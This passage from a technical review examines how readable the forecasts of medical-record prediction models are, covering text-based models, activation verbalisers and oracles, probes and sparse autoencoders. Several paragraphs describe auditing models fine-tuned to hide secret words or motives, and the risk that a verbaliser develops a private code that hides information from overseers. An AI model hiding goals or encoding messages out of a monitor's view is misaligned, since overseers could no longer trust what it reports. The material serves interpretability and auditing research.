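| CLMBR-T-Base, on codes | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Decision trees, on counts | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The language model matched the specialised model, CLMBR-T-Base, without any pretraining on private patient records. On EHRSHOT it did significantly better on three tasks and worse on two. In UK Biobank it did better on six of 25 tasks and worse on none, partly because it could read codes that CLMBR-T-Base had no tokens for. It took nearly 22 hours to encode the benchmark, compared with six minutes for CLMBR-T-Base. The decision trees are a reason for caution about both networks, because they slightly outperformed them on EHRSHOT when all the labelled examples were available,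 and they use inputs that already have names.

In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) tested how much the words themselves contribute to predictions from medical records. They turned MIMIC-IV records into text and trained the language model Mistral-7B first to continue such records and then to predict four outcomes. They then repeated the training with the same network but replaced each medical code's description with a new token unique to that code. The AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. In another version, they kept the descriptions but shuffled them among each patient's events of the same type, so that the text was plausible but wrong. That version scored 0.791, so the model does use the meaning of the words.

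The drop to 0.772 probably overstates the value of language, though, because Mistral was trained on text and had to process thousands of unfamiliar symbols with its original weights frozen. Only small added components and the new tokens' representations could adjust. A 12-layer transformer that Gupta and colleagues trained on codes from the start reached 0.866. For hospital readmission, the two versions of Mistral differed by only 0.009.

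This helps oversight because a clinician can read the model's input without a code book, and can delete a line to see whether the forecast changes. What the text includes is accurate, but it may omit a lot. Hegselmann and colleagues kept only the latest entry for each code and left out dates, because adding simple dates and times made the predictions worse. The woman's list therefore shows that her creatinine is 1.4, but not whether it was 0.8 a year ago.

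The argument fails at the third condition, because a readable record describes the patient, not how the model reached its forecast. Neither study's models give reasons that a reader could trust or distrust. In both studies, the best language-based forecasts come from a formula applied to the network's internal numbers, and the network produces no text. Gupta and colleagues also tested two versions that answer in text, but told both to reply with a single digit and no explanation. One version, which had no training on the task, had an AUROC between 0.528 and 0.627, not far above guessing.

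A 7-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger chatbot might forecast well while writing out its reasoning. Overseers could then monitor that reasoning, with all the weaknesses such monitoring has. Asking an accurate predictor of the kind Gupta and colleagues built for its reasons afterwards would not help much. Its forecast comes from the added formula, while its explanation would come from the part of the network that writes text, and nothing in the training makes the two agree.

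### Accounts written after the forecast

A chatbot that explains a coded model's forecasts without access to its internal states can only guess at the model's reasons, and a guess isn't evidence of those reasons just because it is plausible. For example, a chatbot given the woman's record and the figure of 15% might write that her infected foot and reduced kidney function put her at risk of sepsis, whether or not the model used either fact.

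Imagine two forecasters that both give her 15%. One relies on the foot ulcer and the other on the long gap without recorded care. The chatbot sees the same record and the same number in both cases, so it is equally likely to write any given account:

> P(account | record, 15%, model used the ulcer) = P(account | record, 15%, model used the gap)

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Here the account is equally probable under both explanations, so a reader who thought them equally likely before reading it should still think so afterwards. Better writing or a more capable chatbot doesn't change this. A junior doctor might learn some medicine from the account, including which causes are plausible, but that knowledge comes from the chatbot's training, not from the forecaster.

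A simple test can show the problem to a hospital that is considering such a product. The tester gives the chatbot the same record with a false forecast, say 60% or 2%, and checks whether it explains that figure just as readily. If it does, its explanations can't reveal a bad forecast.

If the chatbot also receives the 20 sampled trajectories, it can report that two of the three deaths followed sepsis, but it still can't determine why the forecaster made sepsis likely. Its guesses are more useful as hypotheses to test than as explanations. If it suggests that the ulcer mattered, an engineer can remove the ulcer from the record, rerun the forecaster, and use the result as evidence.

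### Text that can rebuild an activation

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so they could not train on right answers and instead scored each description by how well another model could rebuild the activation from it.

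The method begins with a language model whose activations the researchers want to understand, called the target. They take its activation at one layer while it processes one token. A copy of the target, the verbaliser, receives this activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs. Another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, is the reconstructor. It reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers the same length as the activation. The training error is the squared distance between the two lists, and the researchers report it as a fraction of variance explained:

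> fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Always guessing the mean would score 0. During training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kinds that led to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the descriptions. The trained pairs of verbaliser and reconstructor explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. The text therefore leaves out at least a fifth of the variance, and a model's decision could depend on that part.

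This score does not reward readable text, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could score very well by developing a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the team gave both copies a warm start before the reinforcement learning. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, described as what a model reading the snippet would be thinking about, and trained the copies on pairs of summaries and activations. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the descriptions stayed readable afterwards. To check for a hidden code, the team paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

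The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the reply. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time without the method and still only 12% to 15% of the time with it.

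The verbaliser often invents details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. A reader can check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no such reference for the claims an overseer wants, which are about the model's internal reasoning.

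The researchers can partly check these descriptions by experiment. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The same kind of edit could show whether a forecast from a health record depends on what a description mentions. Without this test, a description lists what is present in an activation, but it is unclear whether the model uses that information.

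### Asking an activation a question

Natural language autoencoders produce whatever description helps the reconstruction, which may not cover what an auditor wants to know. Anthropic has also developed activation oracles, which take a question together with the activations. An oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the target, with the activations added to its first layer at placeholder positions. Its training has three parts:

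- It answers questions about a target model that is following hidden instructions, for example to talk like a pirate.
- It answers yes-or-no questions about the text the target was reading, such as whether the text is positive in tone.
- It predicts the words just before or after the token an activation came from.

The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks outside this training. One task was to find a secret word that a model hints at but never states, and the researchers asked the oracle directly what the word was.

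The oracle can report its own inferences as the model's. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The oracle might combine the clues and report that the model believes the user is Irish. In a hospital, an oracle with some medical knowledge could read traces of fever, low blood pressure and a foot ulcer in a forecaster's activations and answer that the forecaster suspects sepsis, even though only the oracle had connected these signs. A pointed question makes this worse by suggesting an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

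Another objection is that the translator may only be doing text inversion. An activation holds a lot of information about the words the model has just read, so a translator can give impressive answers by recovering those words and reasoning from them. A person could then learn just as much by reading the input.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence so far that verbalisers can recover more than the input text. They used four open language models and three fine-tuned copies of each, with each copy concealing a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all three copies of a model the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied a verbaliser trained only on the original model. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own hidden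 word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The experiment covered only single words planted by fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether verbalisers can recover other kinds of hidden information.

The amount of text these tools generate limits how widely they could be used. The published verbalisers generate about 130 tokens for each activation. For a patient with the median ETHOS history of 337 tokens, describing every position would take about 44,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors could explain only 5% of positions and keep nearly all of the success rate on three of their four datasets. But the best way to choose those positions was usually by the layout of the chat, such as where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Health records have no such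 layout, so their auditors would need another way to choose positions.

### What a coded model would need

These activation studies used only language models, so they did not test whether their methods can produce readable text from a model of medical codes. Both methods start with a translator that can already write human language. A copy of Curiosity can write only medical tokens. If engineers trained two copies of it to describe and rebuild activations, the description would be a string of codes, and the score would not require those codes to keep their usual meanings.

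The translator would therefore have to be a separate language model, with something to connect it to the coded one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows how to connect different language models with a small network called an adapter, which converts one model's activation into a series of artificial word-like inputs that another model can read. The adapter is trained first on rebuilding the original text from the activation, then on answering questions about that text. With an adapter, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 could read activations from models of the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. On Llama's activations, it scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, compared with 0.379 for Llama reading its own activations.

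These adapters all connect models that were trained on text. An adapter might also work with a coded model at one end, because chatbots that accept pictures use similar adapters to bring in the output of an image network. The training text would be easy to find, since engineers could pair each activation with descriptions of the codes up to that point, or with the doctor's notes from the same visit.

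All of that text is about the patient, so training on it would teach the translator to recover the record from the activation, which is text inversion by design. Nobody has a matching collection of correct statements about why the forecaster raised a risk. Training on reconstruction doesn't require such statements, but short records cause a problem here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their verbalisers cannot just repeat the input, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the input is longer. Gupta and colleagues needed a median of 7.4 language tokens for each medical event, so the woman's five events would take about 37. A translator could therefore copy out her entire record, and since the record determines the activation, a good enough reconstructor could rebuild the activation from the copy. The translator would get an excellent score for text that told her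 doctors only what they already knew.

The study of adapters also ran a control that any medical version should copy, removing the activations but keeping the fine-tuned decoder. The decoder still did much better than an untuned model on classification questions, because it had learned from training what answers usually look like, but it did poorly on specific facts. A medical translator could likewise learn to produce sensible remarks about diabetic patients whatever activation it received. Engineers could catch this by giving it activations from the wrong patient. To test for text inversion, they could adapt the secret-word experiment by planting a fault in one copy of a forecaster, running both copies on the same record, and checking whether the descriptions differ in a way that matches the fault.

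It may be easier to avoid the problem by building the forecaster from a language model. Gupta and colleagues adapted Mistral by adding small trainable components to frozen weights, and Torrielli's team used the same kind of fine-tuning on the models whose secret words the verbalisers recovered. None of the four published verbalisers that Torrielli's team used is for Mistral, but they cover versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so a research group could train a forecaster on one of those models and test its verbaliser directly. The forecaster would take about 300 milliseconds per patient, against 9 for the transformer that reads codes, but the difference hardly matters for a single admission. The larger uncertainty is whether a verbaliser still works after its model has trained on hundreds of thousands of patient histories, which may change a network far more than training it to keep one word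 secret.

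## Looking inside the model: attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also analyze a model's numbers directly, without turning them into prose. They can estimate how much each entry in a patient's record contributed to a forecast, test whether the activations reveal facts such as which hospital treated the patient, or split the activations into parts that might each represent one concept. These methods work as readily on a model of medical codes as on a chatbot. It is less clear whether people can name what the methods find, check it, and use it to catch a fault.

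### Dividing a forecast among the entries in a record

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used method of attribution, which means dividing the credit for a forecast among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the entries in a record, and the payout is the difference they make to the forecast.

Suppose a model predicts that the 58-year-old woman has a 15% risk of dying in hospital. To keep the arithmetic short, an engineer divides the credit for this prediction between only two entries in her record, the foot ulcer and the creatinine result, and runs the model on four versions of the record.

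| Entries left in | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Foot ulcer only | 8% |
| Creatinine only | 7% |
| Both | 15% |

The ulcer adds 3 points if it goes in first and 8 points if the creatinine is already there, so its SHAP value is the average, 5.5 points. The creatinine adds 2 or 7, which averages 4.5. The two values sum to 10 points, the whole gap between 5% and 15%. The same rule covers any number of entries:

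> SHAP value of an entry = average, over every order of adding the entries, of (forecast just after adding it − forecast just before)

A record of 337 tokens has about 10¹⁰¹ possible versions, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of them. Forecasts from generators such as ETHOS also have sampling error. With 20 runs, the standard error would be about 8 points, which is larger than the ulcer's 5.5. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 runs for each version of the record.

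A model that calculates risks directly avoids that problem. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) describes one such model, Delphi-2M, trained on the diagnoses and habits of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It has only 2.2 million parameters and gives a daily rate for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases. For one participant, SHAP showed that a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors found the cancer. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. Each SHAP value belongs to an entry that already has a name, so nobody has to work out what it refers to.

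The team repeated the analysis for 100,639 people to see how each disease affected the predicted rate of every other. They could check some of the results with standard calculations. Death rates calculated from the data matched the model in showing that sepsis raises the risk of death only briefly, whereas the effect of cancer fades over years.

Even so, Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading the values as causes that someone could act on to change a patient's future. In the pancreatic case, some of the digestive diagnoses may have been early effects of an undetected tumour, in which case treating them would not have prevented it. The effects were also often symmetrical, with disease A raising the rate of disease B about as much as B raised A, which is unusual for causal effects. The team attributes this symmetry to the model's internal representation, which places diagnoses that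 occur together close to each other. Some other effects seem to reflect only which source a diagnosis came from.

However, an overseer may not need to know what causes a patient's disease. To find out whether a cancer forecast depends on an order for a scan, the overseer only needs to know what the model responds to. SHAP is designed to measure this, but it runs the model on incomplete records, some of which could not belong to a real patient, such as one that lists insulin but no diabetes. Its ranking of entries therefore needs to be tested separately.

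Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, ran such a test on five models of intensive-care records. They took the events that a method ranked as most important, replaced each with the same patient's nearest other value for that measurement, and scored the method by how far the forecast moved. Across the five models, random rankings scored 0.002 to 0.007, and TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, scored 0.009 to 0.029. Integrated gradients, which uses the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, scored 0.031 to 0.067. A SHAP ranking can therefore be only a little better than chance, and a hospital could run the same test before relying on one. The results do not show that the Delphi-2M values are wrong, since the models and records were of another kind.

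### Testing what the activations reveal

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, proposes probes as a check for shortcuts. Engineers freeze the trained medical model, then train a classifier to predict the hospital, device, department or calendar period from its activations. If the classifier succeeds, the model's forecasts may depend on local habits, such as how often one hospital orders a test, and may fail elsewhere.

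The classifier has to be simple, or researchers might credit the model with something the classifier computed. For example, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), a study of tissue images, predicts an image's medical centre from just the three images with the most similar activations.

Probes can often identify the hospital or device that produced a model's input, but it is hard to tell whether the model learned to make that distinction or the input already made it easy. The most careful work on this uses scans and heart traces. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) probed two pretrained models of brain scans to see which of six sites had made each scan. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.948 and 0.926 at the deepest layer. (With six sites, 0.9 on this scale means being right about 92% of the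 time.) These scores reflect differences that were already in the scans and that the networks passed on. A copy of the network with random weights scored 0.956, and a probe on the scan itself, shrunk to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95.

Rahbar recommends both controls, the untrained copy and the raw input, for every probe of a brain model. They would be easy to run on a health-record model, where the raw input could be a count of each token. If only one hospital uses a certain code, a probe can identify that hospital from the counts alone.

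A third control checks whether differences between patients could explain a probe's result. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) tested ECGFounder, a model of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), on 8,888 recordings from two devices. A probe distinguished the devices with an AUROC of 0.959. But a classifier given only the patient's age, sex and the condition under study reached 0.750, and adding the year of the recording raised this to 0.839. The probe was therefore picking up when the recording was made and how the clinic worked, as well as which device was used.

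It can be hard to say whether a model of health records should encode the information found in it. In *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026), a model of structured records grouped patients by type of intensive care unit, medical or cardiovascular. The paper treats this grouping as clinically meaningful, which is reasonable because people with heart disease go to the cardiac unit. But the grouping could also reflect each unit's routines for ordering tests, and a probe that successfully predicts the unit can't distinguish between these explanations.

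A successful probe also does not show that the forecast depends on the information. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports an example from images of stomach tissue. A classifier identified the hospital correctly 91% of the time, against 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. Subtracting each hospital's average activation cut this to 71%, and a more thorough correction cut it to below 60%. But the more thorough correction did not improve the model's results across hospitals, so the extra information it removed had identified the hospital without affecting the task.

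Removing such information as a precaution can make a model worse. When Rahbar removed the site signal from a brain model, its predictions of a single label did not suffer, but it became worse at outlining the parts of the brain. To find out whether a forecast uses what a probe detects, engineers have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the forecast changes.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information, which may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up. Vallée writes that low decodability, together with good forecasts, "supports, but does not prove" the claim that a model relies on stable physiology.

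Whoever runs a probe chooses its label in advance, such as a hospital, a device or a sensitive diagnosis, so nobody has to work out afterwards what to call the thing it finds. This also means a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for.

### Splitting activations into features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. They usually think each number in an activation helps represent several unrelated things, so people learn little from reading the numbers individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

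In the common TopK version, the list of numbers *h* is the activation, *E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and *a* and *b* are learned offsets:

> *z* = TopK(*E h* + *a*)
>
> *ĥ* = *D z* + *b*
>
> training error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The first line gives every feature in the dictionary a score, keeps the *K* highest and sets the rest to zero. If a dictionary of four features scores 0.4, 3.1, 0.2 and 1.7, and *K* is 2, then *z* is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7). The second line rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. Each feature has a column in *D*, a fixed pattern of numbers, so here *ĥ* is 3.1 times the second column plus 1.7 times the fourth, plus *b*. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and nothing in these equations is specific to language or medicine.

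*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applies the method to FlatASCEND, a generator of health records with 14.5 million parameters and eight layers. Each token stands for a whole event, such as a test result in the highest fifth for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The team trained autoencoders at ten points in the network, using intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV and records of 19,000 outpatients from the INSPECT data set. Each autoencoder represented 384 numbers using a dictionary of 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time.

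The features change a great deal with depth, as these figures for the outpatient data show.

| | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of tokens per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as drugs or laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 100% | 84.8% |

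At the input, a feature responds to almost nothing but a single token. By layer 6, a feature responds to about 30 tokens, and some of the combinations make medical sense. One feature responds to sedatives, opioids and the anaesthetic propofol, which doctors often give together to patients on ventilators. Another responds to high troponin, a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement, and was the strongest single predictor of death among the features.

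Sainsbury and colleagues describe this change as progress from tokens to clinical concepts. The token count alone can't establish that, because a feature that mixed 30 unrelated tokens would score as high. Better evidence is that 92.2% of the layer-6 features draw more than half of their activity from one category. But the categories are as broad as "laboratory test" or "drug", and Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that favoring one category is a weaker property than representing a single concept.

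### Whether the same features come back

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a feature reflects something real in the model, another autoencoder trained on the same activations with a different seed should find it too. Sainsbury and colleagues trained autoencoders with three seeds and paired up the features. They counted a pair as a match if its patterns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At layer 0, 42% of features matched, but only 21% did at layer 6, where the more interesting features are.

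Autoencoders for language models have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds, and recommends publishing the share that persists alongside the reconstruction error. A hospital auditor could therefore write a report on the troponin feature, and a colleague who repeated the training might not find that feature.

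Some of what unstable features capture is consistent across runs, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in each run, but each run divided that region differently.

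The team also built new autoencoders from features that recurred across runs, and these reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. Auditors of a health-record model could do the same and name only the features that recur. If only 21% recur, they would discard most of the dictionary. It isn't known whether the remaining features would be the ones that matter most to a forecast, as they were in GPT-2.

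An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without finding stable features. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained 450 autoencoders on six ECG models and compared their features with 49 measurements that cardiologists use, such as heart rate. HuBERT-ECG's activations were the easiest to reconstruct, but ECG-JEPA had the single features that best tracked the clinical measurements, and ECG-FM had the most repeatable features. On recordings from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, the average similarity of paired features from autoencoders trained with different random seeds ranged from only 0.29 to 0.38. A developer who reported only the reconstruction score could therefore make a model look easier to inspect than it is.

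Yeo's team got steadier results by restricting what a feature can be. A feature in their Temporal Island autoencoder consists of a few clinical variables and up to four windows of time, each with a centre *μ* and a width *σ*:

> weight at time *t* = exp(−(*t* − *μ*)² ÷ 2*σ*²)

A feature might thus cover blood pressure and a drug that raises it, around the twentieth hour in intensive care. When the team retrained the whole system, features had an average similarity of 0.72 and an average variable overlap of 77%. These averages can't be compared directly with FlatASCEND's 21%, which is the share of features above a threshold.

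Some of this tidiness comes from the design. Training penalised features that mixed organ systems. The share of coherent features fell from 91.9% to 36.9% without the time windows and this grouping by organ system. The restrictions may help a reader but also hide connections between organ systems that the underlying model uses.

### What the features leave out

An overseer who reads the features instead of the activations sees only part of the information available to the model. FlatASCEND measured how much is lost by training simple classifiers to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The classifiers used either the layer-6 features, the original (dense) activations, or a plain count of the tokens in the record. The data came from MIMIC-IV and from eICU, which covers 208 hospitals.

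| Input to the classifier | AUROC, eICU | AUROC, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.871 | 0.836 |
| Dense activations | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Token counts | 0.827 | 0.864 |

On eICU the features lost almost nothing. On MIMIC-IV they did worse than a count of tokens, which needs no neural network. Sainsbury and colleagues say this should temper any claim that the features provide interpretability without a loss in predictive performance. When the task was to predict outpatient deaths over three years from one year of records, the features again came last, scoring 0.697 against 0.800 for the activations and 0.785 for the counts, though there were only 41 deaths. The features had scored higher than the activations when the team used complete hospital stays, but those records contain entries, such as orders for comfort care, that reveal the outcome.

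In *CADENCE*, by contrast, classifiers did better on features extracted from an ECG model's activations than on the dense activations themselves. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) split the activations into 8,192 features, which they call atoms. Across 16 diagnoses, the classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.946 on the atoms and 0.929 on the dense activations.

The comparison was not quite even, because the team took each atom's highest value anywhere in the recording but averaged the dense activations. They explain that averaging would dilute brief events such as an extra heartbeat, so part of the atoms' advantage may come from this difference. Still, a heart trace may suit the method better than a health record does. It repeats the same cycle, so one feature can stand for one shape in the wave.

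### Changing a feature to see what happens

A feature can predict death without influencing the model's own forecasts. The direct test is to switch the feature off inside the model and see what changes. The FlatASCEND paper tried this with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors monitor it with a blood test called the INR, which rises as clotting slows. In FlatASCEND's simulated futures, warfarin is associated with a higher INR. If certain features produce that association, switching them off should weaken it.

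The obvious way to do this is to set the features to zero, rebuild the activation from the rest, and put the copy in place of the original. But the copy is imperfect even when nobody has changed a feature, and the error at every position in the record can drown the effect of one change. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore introduced what they call delta mode, which adds only the difference between the edited copy and the unedited copy to the original activation:

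> new *h* = *h* + [*D*(*z* ⊙ *m*) + *b*] − [*D z* + *b*]

Here *m* is a list of multipliers, 0 for each feature to remove and 1 for the others, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The offsets cancel, so removing one feature with a value of 2 subtracts twice that feature's column in *D* from the activation. If no feature is removed, the activation is unchanged. Editing activations this way made the background noise about 86 times smaller.

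The team then switched off features that respond to a high INR and compared the result with that of switching off the same number of random features. They used 200 patients and 200 simulations for each arm. Negative numbers mean a weaker link between warfarin and the INR.

| Intervention | INR features | Random features, average | Random features, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full copy | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
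| Layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, delta mode, stronger change | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

In delta mode, all four effects on the link were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant, because all fell within the range for random features. The team had earlier measured the whole link at +0.052 in a closely related version of the model. In the last experiment, random features shifted the link by about that much on average, which suggests that a change this strong disrupts the model regardless of which features it targets.

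The test also had little statistical power. Each experiment compared against only 10 to 20 random sets, and with ten, a result more extreme than all of them would occur by chance one time in eleven. Nobody has yet established that the features do what their names suggest, but the study doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

CADENCE's intervention gave much cleaner results, but on an easier test. For each of four targets, Duan and colleagues found the atom that contributed most to the score and set it to zero. The score for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring, fell by 0.62, while removing a random atom or one for a different condition changed nothing. The score was a simple weighted sum of the activations, so removing the largest contribution was bound to lower it, and the team had chosen the atom for the other condition because it did not affect that sum. The result shows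 that the score can be traced to particular atoms, which is useful for auditing a classifier built on the model. FlatASCEND's features, by contrast, could affect what the team measured only through the remaining layers and a long simulation.

### Who names a feature

Someone interpreting a feature in a language model can read the passages in which it is active. For a health-record model, the closest equivalent is a list of codes and values, and someone has to decide what they have in common.

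Sometimes the code descriptions are enough to name a feature. One FlatASCEND feature has 84% of its activity on the token for warfarin and the rest on related entries, such as other anticoagulants and INR results, so "warfarin" is a fair name. The troponin feature is harder to name because its top token, high troponin, accounts for only 30% of its activity. The team calls it "elevated troponin with leukocytosis" (a high white cell count). A cardiologist who saw the full list of tokens might call it "heart attack", and an intensive-care doctor might call it "severe illness in general". An auditor would expect different behavior from the model depending on which name they were given.

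How broad a concept is also depends partly on the autoencoder. *Glyph* (2026), which covers medical images, reports and laboratory data, notes that standard TopK autoencoders tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones. It counters this by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, which favours broader features in that part.

Clinicians can judge whether a label is sensible. Four of them rated 30 of the labels that a language model had written for the Temporal Island features, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The team also had a language model explain individual forecasts using either the labelled features or a conventional list of important entries. The explanations based on features were generally better on concept-level reasoning, but without the labels they were no longer clearly better than those based on the list.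 The labels draw on many patients, so they may contain real information about a feature. But Yeo and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may not reflect the forecaster's reasoning, as with any chatbot's account of a forecast.

A better test is whether a name predicts when its feature will be active. Duan and colleagues gave a language model the stretches of ECG that activated a feature most, and had it write a description. The language model then used only that description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to unseen recordings. The median rank correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Only 2% of descriptions were useless by this measure. But the team tested a sample of 1,000 features from the 2,991 that were active clearly and often enough to pass a filter, and those 2,991 are just over a third of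 the dictionary. The other features have no tested name, and an undetected shortcut could be among them.

The same test would suit coded records. A language model given the code descriptions could name a feature from the records that activate it most, then predict its activity in other records. Auditors would need to include records that fit the name but don't activate the feature. If a feature named "sepsis" responds only when a doctor has ordered a particular antibiotic, records of sepsis without that antibiotic will show that the name is wrong.

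They would also need Rahbar's control. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which automatic methods still produced plausible explanations for autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights. The same error seems likely with medical codes, because drugs, tests and diagnoses already occur together in the records. An untrained network could group insulin with high blood sugar, and a doctor would easily name the group.

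## Testing forecasts against what happened to patients

A model's reasons for a forecast are hard to recover, but anyone with the records can check the forecast against what happened. If a model gives a patient a 15% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, then after 30 days she has either returned or not. Open-ended text, such as a chatbot's summary of a difficult case, can rarely be checked so definitely.

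A 15% forecast is compatible with either outcome for a single patient, so the test needs many patients. Evaluators must first decide which entries count as the outcome. Waxler and colleagues, for example, left out patients who came back within a day of discharge, because many of those cases are transfers or clerical errors. Evaluators must also choose a moment of prediction and hide from the model everything that staff entered later. They have to follow each patient to the end of the forecast period, or they will count someone who moved away as someone who stayed well.

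The choice of patients can raise a score without any improvement in the model. Take 1,000 older people, of whom 100 will have a heart attack, and 1,000 young people, of whom none will. Suppose a model knows only which group each person belongs to. Each of the 100 ranks above the 1,000 young people and ties with the 900 older people who stay well, and a tie counts as half:

> AUROC = (1,000 + ½ × 900) ÷ 1,900 = 0.76

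Among the older people alone, who are the ones a doctor would ask about, the same model is guessing and its AUROC is 0.5.

### Curiosity against models built for one task

Waxler and colleagues tested the first Curiosity on 78 tasks. For comparison, they trained three kinds of ordinary model on each task: a regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and a transformer that started from random weights. These models learned from up to 5 million patient histories with known outcomes. Curiosity was not trained for any particular task and only generated patients' futures, so beating the best of the three is a demanding standard.

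| Task | Largest Curiosity against the best task-specific model, by AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complications and test results after a new diabetes drug | Better on most tasks |
| Complications after a change in blood pressure treatment | As good or better on 6 of 10 |
| Complications after a change in cholesterol treatment | Worse on every diagnosis |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease within two years | Better on 4 of 5 |
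| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Better on 1 of 6 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Better (0.770 against 0.717) |

The cholesterol tasks show why a model's score should be compared with those of other models. Curiosity had an excellent-looking AUROC of 0.93 for predicting a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year of a change in treatment, but a task-specific model did better. One possible reason is that a model trained on millions of labelled patients has little need for what a foundation model learns from other data. That doesn't explain why Curiosity did well on the diabetes tasks, where labelled patients were presumably plentiful too.

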